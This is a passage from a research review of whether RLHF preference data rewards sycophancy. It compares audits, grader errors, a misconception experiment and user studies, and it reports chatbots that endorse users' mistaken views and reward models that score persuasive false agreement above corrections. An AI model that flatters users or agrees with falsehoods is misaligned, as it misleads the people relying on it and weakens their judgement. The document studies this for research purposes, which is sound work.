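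The +23.4 needs some caution for other reasons too. A slice of 100 pairs, half of them ties, would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±13 points. An example can also have several content labels, but its validity label comes from its worst claim, so some of these examples may contain a moral claim and be labeled invalid because of a factual one. Where the invalid claim is moral, Gemini assigned the "invalid" label, and a voter who chose the agreeing response may have disagreed with that label about the quarrel rather than wanted flattery.

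The margin also varies with the user's attitude. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims but seemed open to correction, the margin was −3.5, so the response that agreed less won slightly more often. For the same kind of user and claim, the margin was +6.7 in HH-RLHF and +4.1 in Community Alignment. On valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin was +21.8 for users who seemed closed to correction and +13.4 for users who seemed open to it. Chatbot Arena also has the largest share of closed users of the three datasets, which raises its overall margin.

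Higher stakes had no consistent effect on the margin. In Chatbot Arena, it rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims. It fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF and stayed close to zero in Community Alignment.

Community Alignment's raters also do not reliably penalize false agreement. Among annotators in the United States, the margin on invalid factual claims was 10.1 points in favor of agreement. That figure is based on 375 pairs from only about 125 choices. Counting each choice as one observation gives a confidence interval of about ±12 points, so the data are compatible with either no preference or a sizeable preference for agreeing with falsehoods.

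The grader also judged, yes or no, whether each response agreed when it should not have. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred response had this fault in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected one had it in 8.8%. The margin was +2.0 percentage points after rounding, compared with +2.3 in HH-RLHF and +0.1 in Community Alignment. The grader separately judged whether each response had the opposite fault, strongly challenging a user who was right. Preferred responses had that fault less often in all three datasets, with margins of −4.1 in Chatbot Arena, −2.5 in HH-RLHF and −0.7 in Community Alignment.

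Raters disliked wrongful objections at least as much as they liked wrongful agreement, and twice as much in Chatbot Arena. A developer who reweights the data should therefore change the weights only for the slices where agreement is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend much the same, but they did not train a model on any of these labels, so they did not measure how much the margins matter in training.

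### Approval without an explicit claim

A response can flatter a user who hasn't made an explicit claim. For example, someone who asks how to get a sister to apologise assumes that the sister was wrong without saying so. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured three ways a response can protect a user's self-image: offering emotional validation, being indirect (hedging or making vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance), and accepting the user's framing without questioning it.

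GPT-4o judged whether each response showed each of the three behaviours. The researchers compared its labels with the majority view of three expert annotators on 450 examples, 150 for each behaviour, and found at least 83% agreement on each. They then graded two sets of preference data. One contained response pairs for 1,445 requests for advice from LMSYS, UltraFeedback and PRISM, and the other contained 10,000 randomly sampled pairs from HH-RLHF.

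| Behaviour | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

For a yes-or-no behaviour, the difference between the two rates equals the win-loss margin, because pairs in which both or neither of the responses show the behaviour cancel out. The margins are therefore +5 points on advice and +1 in HH-RLHF for validation, and +4 and +6 for indirectness. All four are statistically significant, but the differences for framing are not.

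Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference data rewards social sycophancy. Their result is evidence that the data slightly rewards warmth and hedging, but it doesn't show that the reward was misplaced. The grading of these pairs didn't separate users who deserved validation from users who didn't, so comforting someone who is grieving counts the same as comforting someone who has just insulted their daughter. The advice data also mixes different types of raters, since the UltraFeedback scores come from GPT-4 rather than people.

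The framing result is the most relevant to the oak example. Telling the user where to put a bench under the tree accepts the question's premise, and raters showed no overall preference for responses that accept the premise. Many premises are sound, though, so this result could hide a preference for accepting false premises that is offset by an equal preference for questioning sound ones.

### Features that nobody chose in advance

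The audits so far can find only what the researchers thought to measure. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead describes a way to derive written principles from the preference data itself and test them with AI annotators. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues first look for patterns in the responses, then use a language model to put them into words.

The method starts with an embedding model, which converts each response in a pair into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's shows how the two differ. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small network, then learns to reconstruct this difference using about four features from a set of 32.

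At this point each feature is only a number, so GPT-5 reads five pairs in which that number is large and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the model's labels don't significantly match its values. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each remaining feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

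Even before anyone looks at the raters' choices, the features show what the dataset can measure. If both responses to every prompt agreed equally with the user, no number of labels could show whether raters prefer agreement. Community Alignment comes close to this problem, because the two responses agree equally with the user in 70% of its pairs.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. Their features averaged 0.672 on a measure of predictive accuracy where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. Some annotators in Community Alignment had written down why they chose a response. An LLM judge matched 60.4% of these explanations to at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive ones. The method also found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse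 Constitutional AI*.

A list about sycophancy would have missed several of the findings. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the clearest examples were refusals of toxic requests that the other response had fulfilled. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its other scores did not measurably change. This is good evidence that a pattern found in an audit can carry over into a reward model, though the pattern here concerned refusals rather than agreement.

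A feature's description can be misleading, however. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. A reward model trained on these labels might still penalise it where it is relevant. Similarly, if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model might learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

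Averages can also hide differences between raters. Community Alignment's annotators strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. If a dataset identifies its raters, an audit could estimate each rater's margin for agreement in the same way, and show whether a small average margin reflects general indifference or two groups with opposite tastes.

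The method has two large gaps when used to separate agreement from correctness. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. They also embedded only the responses, without the prompts, but whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user said. "Lightning can strike twice" agrees with a user who already believes it and corrects one who doesn't. The method can detect agreement only through explicit wording such as "you're right", so failing to find a feature for agreement would be weak evidence that raters don't care about it.

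### Where the audits conflict

Sharma and colleagues call matching the user's beliefs one of the most predictive features in HH-RLHF, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement in the same dataset weak, but their figures are similar. In the regression, an advantage on a single feature raised the chance of winning to at most about 56%, and in the later audit the more agreeing response won 59% of the pairs that differed in agreement. Agreement was strong only relative to the other features, all of which were weak. The regression would also be expected to give a lower figure if agreeing responses tend to be better written or more relevant, because it weights those qualities separately. But the two audits used different graders and different definitions of agreement, and those differences may explain the three-point gap instead.

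Two analyses of HH-RLHF conflict on directness. Cheng and colleagues found more indirectness in the preferred responses, while Movva and colleagues found that responses lost 14 points when they expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. The definitions differ, since a response can answer a question fully and still make only vague suggestions. Length may also contribute, because long answers have more room for hedging and raters often prefer them. Only Movva and colleagues' regression holds length constant. Repeating Cheng and colleagues' ELEPHANT comparison on pairs of similar length would test whether length helps explain the conflict.

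Some pairs contain a hedged correction and a confident agreement. If raters choose the agreement because they dislike hedging, an audit that records only agreement with the user will count that choice as a preference for agreement.

Community Alignment looks almost neutral in the Meta audit, with an overall margin of +1.5, yet Movva and colleagues found that its raters have a 12-point preference for responses that frame things optimistically and leave out criticism. Both results can be right. This feature appears in about 10% of pairs, so its effect across the whole dataset is little more than one point, and being optimistic about a plan is different from endorsing a claim. A developer who trains a model to comment on business plans should worry more about the 12-point preference than the overall margin.

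### What a mistaken grader would do

Every audit here depends on a language model's reading of the responses, and its mistakes affect the results in different ways.

Random mistakes about which response agrees more make the measured margin too small. Suppose the more agreeing response really wins 65% of the pairs that differ, and the grader gets the direction backwards in a fifth of those pairs. The measured rate will then be 59%, which is the figure for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

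Mistakes of this kind are probably common. Bhattacharjee and colleagues regraded many of the pairs with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the 14,201 pairs that all three models graded, any two of them agreed on which response was more validating, or that neither was, only 54% to 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two graders always agree, was between 0.29 and 0.41.

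The researchers' checks against people look much better, but they covered only the grader's yes-or-no verdict, not the seven-step scale behind the main margins. Three of the researchers labelled 299 responses as inappropriate agreement or not, discussed their disagreements, and settled on final labels. The grader matched the majority on 275 (92%). On a separate set of 99 responses, it matched the agreed verdict of five experts on 92. The remaining errors on the 99 responses were mostly confusions between similar response types, such as implicit and explicit validation, and the margin counts a one-step difference the same as a six-step difference.

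The yes-or-no verdict has its own bias. In all 24 cases where the grader disagreed with the authors' majority, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority didn't. The grader therefore probably overstates how common inappropriate agreement is, but this distorts the margin only if the false flags are more common for preferred responses than for rejected ones.

The other graders did confirm the direction of the main result.

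| Grader | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | +7.1 | +10.2 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +9.2 | +9.2 | +3.4 |

The margin was positive in every case and smallest in Community Alignment. But with Claude as the grader, Chatbot Arena had a larger margin than HH-RLHF. Sampling error on the first HH-RLHF figure is only about ±1.1 points, so the choice of grader and the somewhat different sets of pairs each grader covered add more uncertainty than the sample size does.

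Regrading does not correct mistakes that all graders share. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are really ties, and the grader breaks a fifth of those ties in favour of the longer response. If raters choose the longer response 65% of the time, a margin of +3 appears even though no rater prefers agreement, which is twice the margin in Community Alignment. A similar grading bias could explain the small differences in ELEPHANT. GPT-4o found emotional validation in only 4% to 5% of HH-RLHF responses, so a slight tendency to see it in longer or better-written ones would be enough to produce the one-point difference.

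Mistakes about validity do more damage, because false claims are usually the minority. In the invented dataset from the previous section, the agreeing response won 85% of the pairs with the 800 users who were right and 40% of those with the 200 who were wrong. If the grader mislabels 10% of the claims in each group, the slice marked "wrong" will contain 180 users who are wrong and 80 who are right. The agreeing response wins 54% of that slice. An auditor would conclude that raters prefer agreement when the user is wrong, when they actually prefer the correction.

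Such contamination might explain some of the small positive margins on invalid claims, such as the +3.4 in HH-RLHF. It is a poor explanation for the +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, because the two slices of valid claims reported for that dataset have margins of +14.2 and +11.5, so mixing in similar pairs would lower the figure.

The regression by Sharma and colleagues is vulnerable in another way, because it relies on GPT-4 to recognise the truth. Suppose raters care only about correctness and choose the correct response in 80% of mixed pairs, and 80% of users are right. If the grader picks the wrong response as the truthful one in 20% of pairs, the agreeing response will win 76% of the pairs where the grader thinks the user is right and exactly half of those where it thinks the user is wrong. Solving for the two weights as before gives

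$$a+c=1.18,\qquad a-c=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=c=0.59$$

The regression would give agreement exactly as much weight as truth, although raters don't value agreement at all. Because most users are right, agreement serves as a second, cleaner measure of correctness and gets some of the weight that belongs to truthfulness. The researchers checked GPT-4's labels by hand and thought they were good, and they found similar results with labels from Claude 2. But truthfulness is harder to judge from the text than agreement is, so some of the weight they found on agreement may belong to truthfulness.

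Automatically discovered features can introduce a different error because their descriptions may be inaccurate. Across the seven datasets, the correlation between a feature's values and the labels produced from its description averaged 0.33, and about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed the significance test. The regression weight applies to the feature's values, which the description matches only loosely. Movva and colleagues advise treating each description as a starting point and reading the examples behind it.

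Hand-checking is most valuable for the claims that the grader marked false. In the invented dataset, this would mean checking 260 claims instead of 1,000, and removing the 80 that are actually true would bring the agreeing response's win rate back to 40%. The 20 false claims that the grader missed would remain among more than 700 true ones, where they have little effect. Hand-checking is unnecessary only when researchers choose questions with known answers before collecting the labels, as Sharma and colleagues did in a separate experiment on common misconceptions.

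## Testing raters on questions with known answers

An experiment gives researchers more control than an audit, which is limited to what users happened to say and what raters happened to believe. Researchers choose questions with known answers before collecting any labels, so they don't need a language model to estimate which claims are true. They then randomly assign a belief to the user in each prompt, so the difficulty of the question can't explain any effect of the user's view.

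Questions with settled answers leave out most quarrels and life decisions, and in Chatbot Arena the preference for agreement was largest on invalid moral claims. Raters who suspect they are being tested may also read more carefully than they normally do. Although an experiment can show why raters choose as they do, measuring how often the problem occurs in a real dataset requires an audit.

### Separating the truth, the user's view and the rater's view

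A clean design has six steps:

1. Choose questions with a settled answer and a popular wrong one, such as whether lightning can strike the same place twice.
2. Ask each rater for their own answer, with "don't know" as an option. Do this some days before the main task and among unrelated questions, because people who have just committed to an answer may stick to it for the sake of consistency.
3. Write a correct and an incorrect response with the same length, tone and amount of explanation. Neither should mention the user's opinion, so that the same two texts work whatever the user believes.
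4. For each rater, pick at random whether the user in the prompt believes the correct answer, believes the wrong one or simply asks.
5. Show the two responses in random order and record which one the rater prefers.
6. Show a few of the same comparisons again weeks later, to find out whether raters repeat their choices.

The analysis extends the earlier model, in which a response gained $c$ points for being correct and $a$ points for agreeing with the user. It adds $b$ points for matching what the rater already believed:

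$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct response wins})}{P(\text{incorrect response wins})}=c+a\,u+b\,s$$

Here $u$ is +1 if the user believes the correct answer, −1 if the user believes the wrong one and 0 if the user gives no view. The variable $s$ encodes the rater's own belief in the same way. The constant $c$ is how strongly a rater favors the correct answer without knowing it or seeing the user's opinion, perhaps because the correct explanation makes more sense.

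Suppose that $c=0.5$, $a=0.3$ and $b=0.8$. The correct response would then win at these rates:

| | User is right | User gives no view | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater believes the correct answer | 83% | 79% | 73% |
| Rater doesn't know | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| Rater believes the wrong answer | 50% | 43% | 35% |

Each row shows the effect of the user's view on raters who hold the same belief, and each column shows the effect of the rater's belief when the user's view stays the same.

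On Chatbot Arena, the user is also the rater, so the data cover only the diagonal of the table (83%, 62% and 35%). These rates determine the sum $a+b$ but not $a$ and $b$ separately. An analyst who ignored the rater's own belief would attribute the whole sum, 1.1, to agreement with the user, when the true weight on agreement is 0.3.

The user's view is assigned at random, so $a$ measures its causal effect, including any tendency of raters to treat that view as evidence. Raters' beliefs are not randomized, and raters who know more may also read more carefully, so $b$ could include the effect of that extra care. Giving a random half of the raters a reliable source to read beforehand would help separate knowledge from care. With 1,000 labels, half with a correct user and half with a mistaken one, the 95% confidence interval for $a$ would be about ±0.14 if the labels were independent. In a real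 study, several labels would come from each rater and each question, so it would need more labels for the same precision.

None of the experiments described below estimates all three weights, but each covers part of the design.

### The misconception experiment

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, so they knew in advance that each claim was false. About half came from either TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, or Maintenance Phase, a podcast about dubious health advice. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them with web searches. They then asked Claude 2 how likely each misconception was to be true, and used its answers to sort the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty. The easiest level includes the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest includes the belief that the sun looks yellow from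 space.

In every prompt, the user states the misconception and asks for a comment. There were three kinds of response:

- a bare correction, which a person wrote and which gives no details
- an explained correction, which gives the reasons the user is wrong
- an agreeing response, which argues for the misconception as convincingly as possible

A version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness wrote the explained corrections and the agreeing responses. To make the agreeing responses as persuasive as possible, the researchers sampled 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

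The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response scored higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence that the reward model prefers agreement than it looks, because it comes from comparing a developed argument with a plain denial. A reward model that only favored explanations would produce much the same result. Comparing a bare agreement with a bare correction would remove this problem. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, although the paper describes picking the best of 4,096 attempts only for the agreeing responses.

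The 45% figure also comes from few items. The hardest level has about 33 misconceptions, so the agreeing response won on about 15, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 28% to 62%. Some of those items are disputable, including the claims that learning a foreign language improves critical thinking and that the Weight Watchers programme, which dates from the 1960s, is "sensible and long-standing". The researchers warn that some misconceptions in their dataset may be true, and recommend a larger dataset with more thorough fact-checking for a definitive test.

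Sorting the items by Claude 2's beliefs creates another complication, because the hardest level contains the claims that Claude 2 found most plausible. If Claude 2's reward model came from a similar starting model, it may have leaned towards those claims because it had learned them as facts, much like a human rater who shares the user's mistake.

The researchers also tested the reward model in best-of-N selection. They prompted a model to agree with the misconceptions, drew 4,096 responses to each, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. At the hardest level, about 75% of the selected responses failed to refute the misconception. With an ideal reward model that always prefers a truthful response, the figure was about 25%, presumably because some misconceptions had no truthful response among the 4,096. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, a truthful response was available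 but the reward model scored a false one higher.

For the human part of the experiment, five crowdworkers compared each agreeing response with the explained correction, without access to the internet or other fact-checking tools. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The researchers also combined the five votes by majority. This helps only when a typical worker is more likely to be right than wrong. If each worker independently has a 70% chance of choosing the correction, a majority of five will choose it 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority will choose it only 41% of the time.

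These workers were not the users who held the misconception, so the agreeing response did not flatter them. Workers who chose it were most likely persuaded by its argument or already believed the claim. The published results group votes by difficulty, not by what each worker believed, so they don't distinguish between these two explanations. They also don't isolate the user's influence, because the user states the misconception in every prompt. Workers might have chosen the same false arguments in answer to a neutral question.

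What the experiment does establish is that a well-written argument for a falsehood can win votes from people with no stake in it.

### What confident wording does

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much a confident tone sways raters. The tasks were summarising news articles, describing products and giving how-to instructions, where the user has no opinion for the response to agree with.

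The researchers first examined what an overall quality score measures. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each of 900 outputs contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a factual mistake, repetition or a refusal to answer. A different group scored the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5. The researchers then predicted the scores from the errors using Lasso regression, a form of linear regression that pushes small weights to exactly zero. Each remaining weight estimates how much the score falls when the error is present.

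Six of the ten error types lowered the score, and refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency, where the output misreported information from the request, had much smaller weights. The other four types had no weight, but they were too rare to tell much about.

A low weight on factual errors could mean that raters don't mind them or that they don't notice them. A second check suggests that raters have trouble noticing them. The researchers sometimes showed workers a response that the same model had written for a different request. These responses were irrelevant but no less accurate, and workers had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked the responses as less factual. Raters who think a response is bad seem to judge it less accurate as a result, so asking them to score truthfulness separately does not guarantee that the score measures only truthfulness.

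To test tone directly, the researchers added hidden instructions for the models to write in one of four ways: cautiously and uncertainly, with authority, in simple words, or in complex technical language. Because these instructions might change how many mistakes a model makes, they also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates and compare them with the crowdworkers' judgements.

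Crowdworkers generally missed factual errors and inconsistencies, more when the writing was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. They thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than normal ones, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious responses, probably because these were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language did not noticeably change the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors.

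Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. The researchers leave the cause open. Confident writing may raise the quality score, or people may perceive good answers as confident. The comparison with the 300 checked examples is stronger evidence because the researchers varied the tone themselves and had reference judgements that were close to the truth. Its main weakness is that they also supplied those judgements.

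A difference in tone between the two responses in a mixed pair can badly distort the estimated weights. Suppose raters don't care at all about agreement ($a=0$), give correctness a weight of 1, and give confident wording a weight of 0.8. Suppose also that responses agreeing with the user are always confident and responses correcting the user always hedge. The agreeing response then leads by 1.8 points where the user is right and trails by 0.2 where the user is wrong, so it wins 86% and 45% of the time. Solving for two weights as before gives

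$$a+c=1.8,\qquad a-c=-0.2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=0.8,\quad c=1.0$$

If the response that agrees with the user is always the more confidently worded one, any effect of confident wording on raters would look like a preference for agreement. Matching the tone of the two responses prevents this. Alternatively, researchers can write a confident and a hedged version of each response, pair the versions at random, and estimate the effect of tone separately.

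### Whether users want more agreement

The raters in both experiments judged answers to other people's requests. People who ask for advice about their own lives have more reason to enjoy being told they are right. The results of two large experiments on users seem to conflict on how much this matters.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, but they did not see that verdict. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

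People rated the quality of the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. In the live conversations, endorsement made people less willing to repair the relationship and about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right. Users voting in such cases would reward the reply that left them with worse judgement, at least by the Reddit verdicts in the imagined disputes.

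One of the experiments also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. This had no significant effect on the quality ratings, so the higher ratings seem to have come from the endorsement itself, not from a friendlier tone. However, the researchers did not vary how confident the replies sounded.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill or choosing how much to give a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, they either decided alone or first talked to one of two chatbots. The chatbots had the same instructions, except that one was also told to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

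The extra instruction raised the share of arguments on the user's side from 62% to 77% and made the chatbot more flattering in every task. But people did not like it more, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They also chose whether a later conversation would use the same chatbot, and the researchers carried out that choice for a random 1% of participants. Participants chose the more sycophantic chatbot 1.5 percentage points less often, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3.1 to +0.1.

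Those effects are tiny, but they nearly rule out a preference for more sycophancy. By comparison, people chose to keep a chatbot 5.6 points more often when it ran on the newer of the two underlying models.

Differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the conflict. Both studies recruited people in the United States, with average ages of 38 and 43, and slightly more than half of each sample were women.

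The measures differ more. Cheng and colleagues asked for ratings and intentions, while Conlon and Schwardmann also attached a real consequence to one answer. That consequence does not seem to explain why the two studies' results differ. People might say they like flattery and then avoid it when their choice has consequences, but in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the ratings without consequences pointed in the same direction as the choice with one.

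The tasks could matter a good deal. Being told that you were right in a quarrel protects your opinion of yourself in a way that being told your savings plan is good probably doesn't. Neither study gave the same people both kinds of task, so this explanation is untested.

The most important difference is probably what each study compared. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as endorsement. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, with a more sycophantic one. They point out that their result does not show that people dislike sycophancy as such, and that existing models may already be close to the level of sycophancy users like best. People could dislike being opposed without wanting extra praise.

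A later study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), supports that reading. It used different instructions to create four versions of one model. An "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement, a baseline version had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. Two hundred people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

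On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The baseline did not differ significantly from either sycophantic version. Satisfaction therefore rose from the objective version to the baseline, then levelled off. The contrast with Cheng and colleagues covers the rise, and the contrast with Conlon and Schwardmann covers the levelling off.

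In separate tests on TruthfulQA, where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 82% of its answers correct, the baseline with 60% and the strongly sycophantic version with 9%. The participants never saw these answers, and the policy questions they did discuss have no correct answer, so the results don't show that people preferred less accurate answers. Naveed and Fain also note that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed. People may have disliked how the objective version disagreed with them, rather than the disagreement itself.

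The levelling-off does not appear everywhere. In one of the experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them. The reported test statistic implies that the other 227 people split 125 to 102 between the other two, so the sycophantic chatbot was chosen at least twice as often as the neutral one.

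People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were not significantly more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This may explain part of the difference from Conlon and Schwardmann, whose participants had a decision to make and a few minutes to get help with it. A chatbot instructed to be neutral may also agree less than an ordinary commercial chatbot, which would put this comparison back on the rising part of the curve. Researchers at Bocconi University and Stanford registered a trial in May, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (2026), which may provide more evidence.

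How these studies apply to preference data depends on which responses are being compared. If one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, the choice is close to the contrast between endorsement and disapproval, so users who vote on their own disputes may well reward the wrong response. If both responses agree with the user and one is just more effusive, the studies give less reason to expect users to prefer the effusive one.

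### Whether a rater would make the same choice again

All of these estimates assume that a label reflects something stable about the rater. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this by finding cases where a person had scored the same or nearly the same content more than once. They used two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is. Two scores counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

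By that standard, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM were inconsistent, as were 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and zero to a reworded version.

Inconsistent raters in PluriHarms also tended to give lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65, so their inconsistency does not simply cancel out. Part of this correlation may be mechanical, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Raters' demographic and psychological information did little to predict who would be inconsistent, so inconsistent raters are hard to screen out in advance.

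The researchers' explanation of the inconsistencies is more tentative than the counts. They propose four categories: having no real opinion, making one up on the spot, misreading the task, and holding a genuine but unsettled view. They sorted 44 PRISM cases with identical content into these categories and attributed 57% to having no real opinion. The sorting relied on judging whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about. It also covered only cases that had failed the 15-point test, so the 57% can't be used to estimate how many labels in general lack an opinion behind them. The researchers also propose excluding or downweighting such labels, but they say the effect on reward models is still unknown.

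Scores may also be less stable than choices. A rater can give a response 60 one day and 80 the next while preferring it to the alternative both times. The design above therefore repeats whole comparisons instead of collecting scores.

Random choices would make every weight look smaller. In the hypothetical table, raters who know the answer choose the correct response 83% of the time when the user is right and 73% when the user is wrong. If a fifth of their labels were random, those rates would fall to about 77% and 68%, and the estimate of $a$ would drop from 0.30 to 0.20.

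Repeating a comparison can also miss a problem that affects the rater both times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long or distressing work could shift what raters reward, possibly in the same direction for many of them. Suppose rested raters choose the response that agrees with the user 40% of the time, strained raters choose it 60% of the time, and strained raters supply 30% of the labels. The overall rate would be 46%, and collecting more labels under the same conditions would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the rested raters' 40%.

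This is a hypothesis with five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, not a finding about raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with less about people who compare chatbot responses. They also propose a broader effect than sycophancy, since a strained rater might reward emotional validation even when the user has stated no belief.

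An experiment that randomizes the user's view could test part of the idea with little extra work. Researchers would record how long each rater has been working, spread the three versions of the user's view evenly across the shift, and check whether $a$ is larger in the last hour than in the first.

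## Choosing who labels: crowd workers, experts, the user or a model

Knowing why raters reward false agreement helps a developer decide who should label the data. An expert is less likely than a crowd worker to share the user's mistake, but may still prefer the kinder answer. The user knows best what the question meant, but is also the most likely to hold the mistaken belief. A language model can label a million comparisons cheaply, but one badly worded instruction affects every label.

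### Experts and crowd workers on the same answers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared expert and crowd labels in MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowd workers and two experts labelled each comparison.

The main analysis covers the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these, including cases where only one group chose a tie, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. These comparisons are probably easier than average, because the raters within each group agreed about them. Across the full dataset, the groups picked opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons, depending on how split votes are settled.

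A second dataset, MT-Bench, gave similar figures. Its creators and a group of recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 comparisons and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

Hiring different raters therefore changes many labels, but these results don't show that experts are right more often, because Jha had no answer key to compare the labels with. The two experts on a MultiPref comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. If each comparison has one correct label, at least one expert was wrong in every disagreement, so on average the experts were wrong at least a quarter of the time. But many of the comparisons may have no single correct label, and for those it makes little sense to ask who was more accurate.

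Some of the 9.2% could also be due to chance. If experts and crowd workers had the same tastes, and each rater independently had an 82% chance of choosing the more popular response, the expert pair and the crowd pair would still pick opposite winners in about 9% of the comparisons where both pairs were unanimous. Shuffling the four labels on each comparison into two random pairs and counting again would show how much expertise matters. If the pairs still picked opposite winners as often, expertise would explain none of these disagreements.

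People also sometimes choose differently when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. Those comparisons concerned how a model uses its memory of a person, so the figure may not apply to other kinds of comparison, but this inconsistency probably explains some of the disagreement between experts.

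The six MultiPref models rank in the same order whether experts or crowd workers label the data. Changing the raters typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and the order held partly by luck, because most of these models were further apart than that. Jha estimates that the same change would have an 86% chance of changing the position of at least one model in a ranking of ten, and would almost certainly do so in a ranking of twenty.

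A stable ranking is weak evidence about reward models, which learn from individual labels. Training on enough comparisons will mostly average out random differences between experts and crowd workers, but not a consistent difference in how they treat mistaken users. Jha did not separate the comparisons by whether the user was right, so we can't tell from the data whether the groups differ in this way.

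### How often raters find a known answer

*Style Over Substance* (2023) tested raters on answers with planted factual mistakes. Experts were good at spotting the mistakes, though they missed some. Crowd workers rated short answers with several major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones. The flawed answers had an Elo score of 955 and the correct ones 963, which means the correct answer would win about 51% of the time.

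Crowd workers can do better than that. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, generated pairs of long factual responses and inserted errors into one response in each pair. Three non-expert raters called a tie 18% of the time. When they picked a winner, it was the correct response 76.83% of the time. Counting each tie as half a correct choice puts their accuracy at about 72%.

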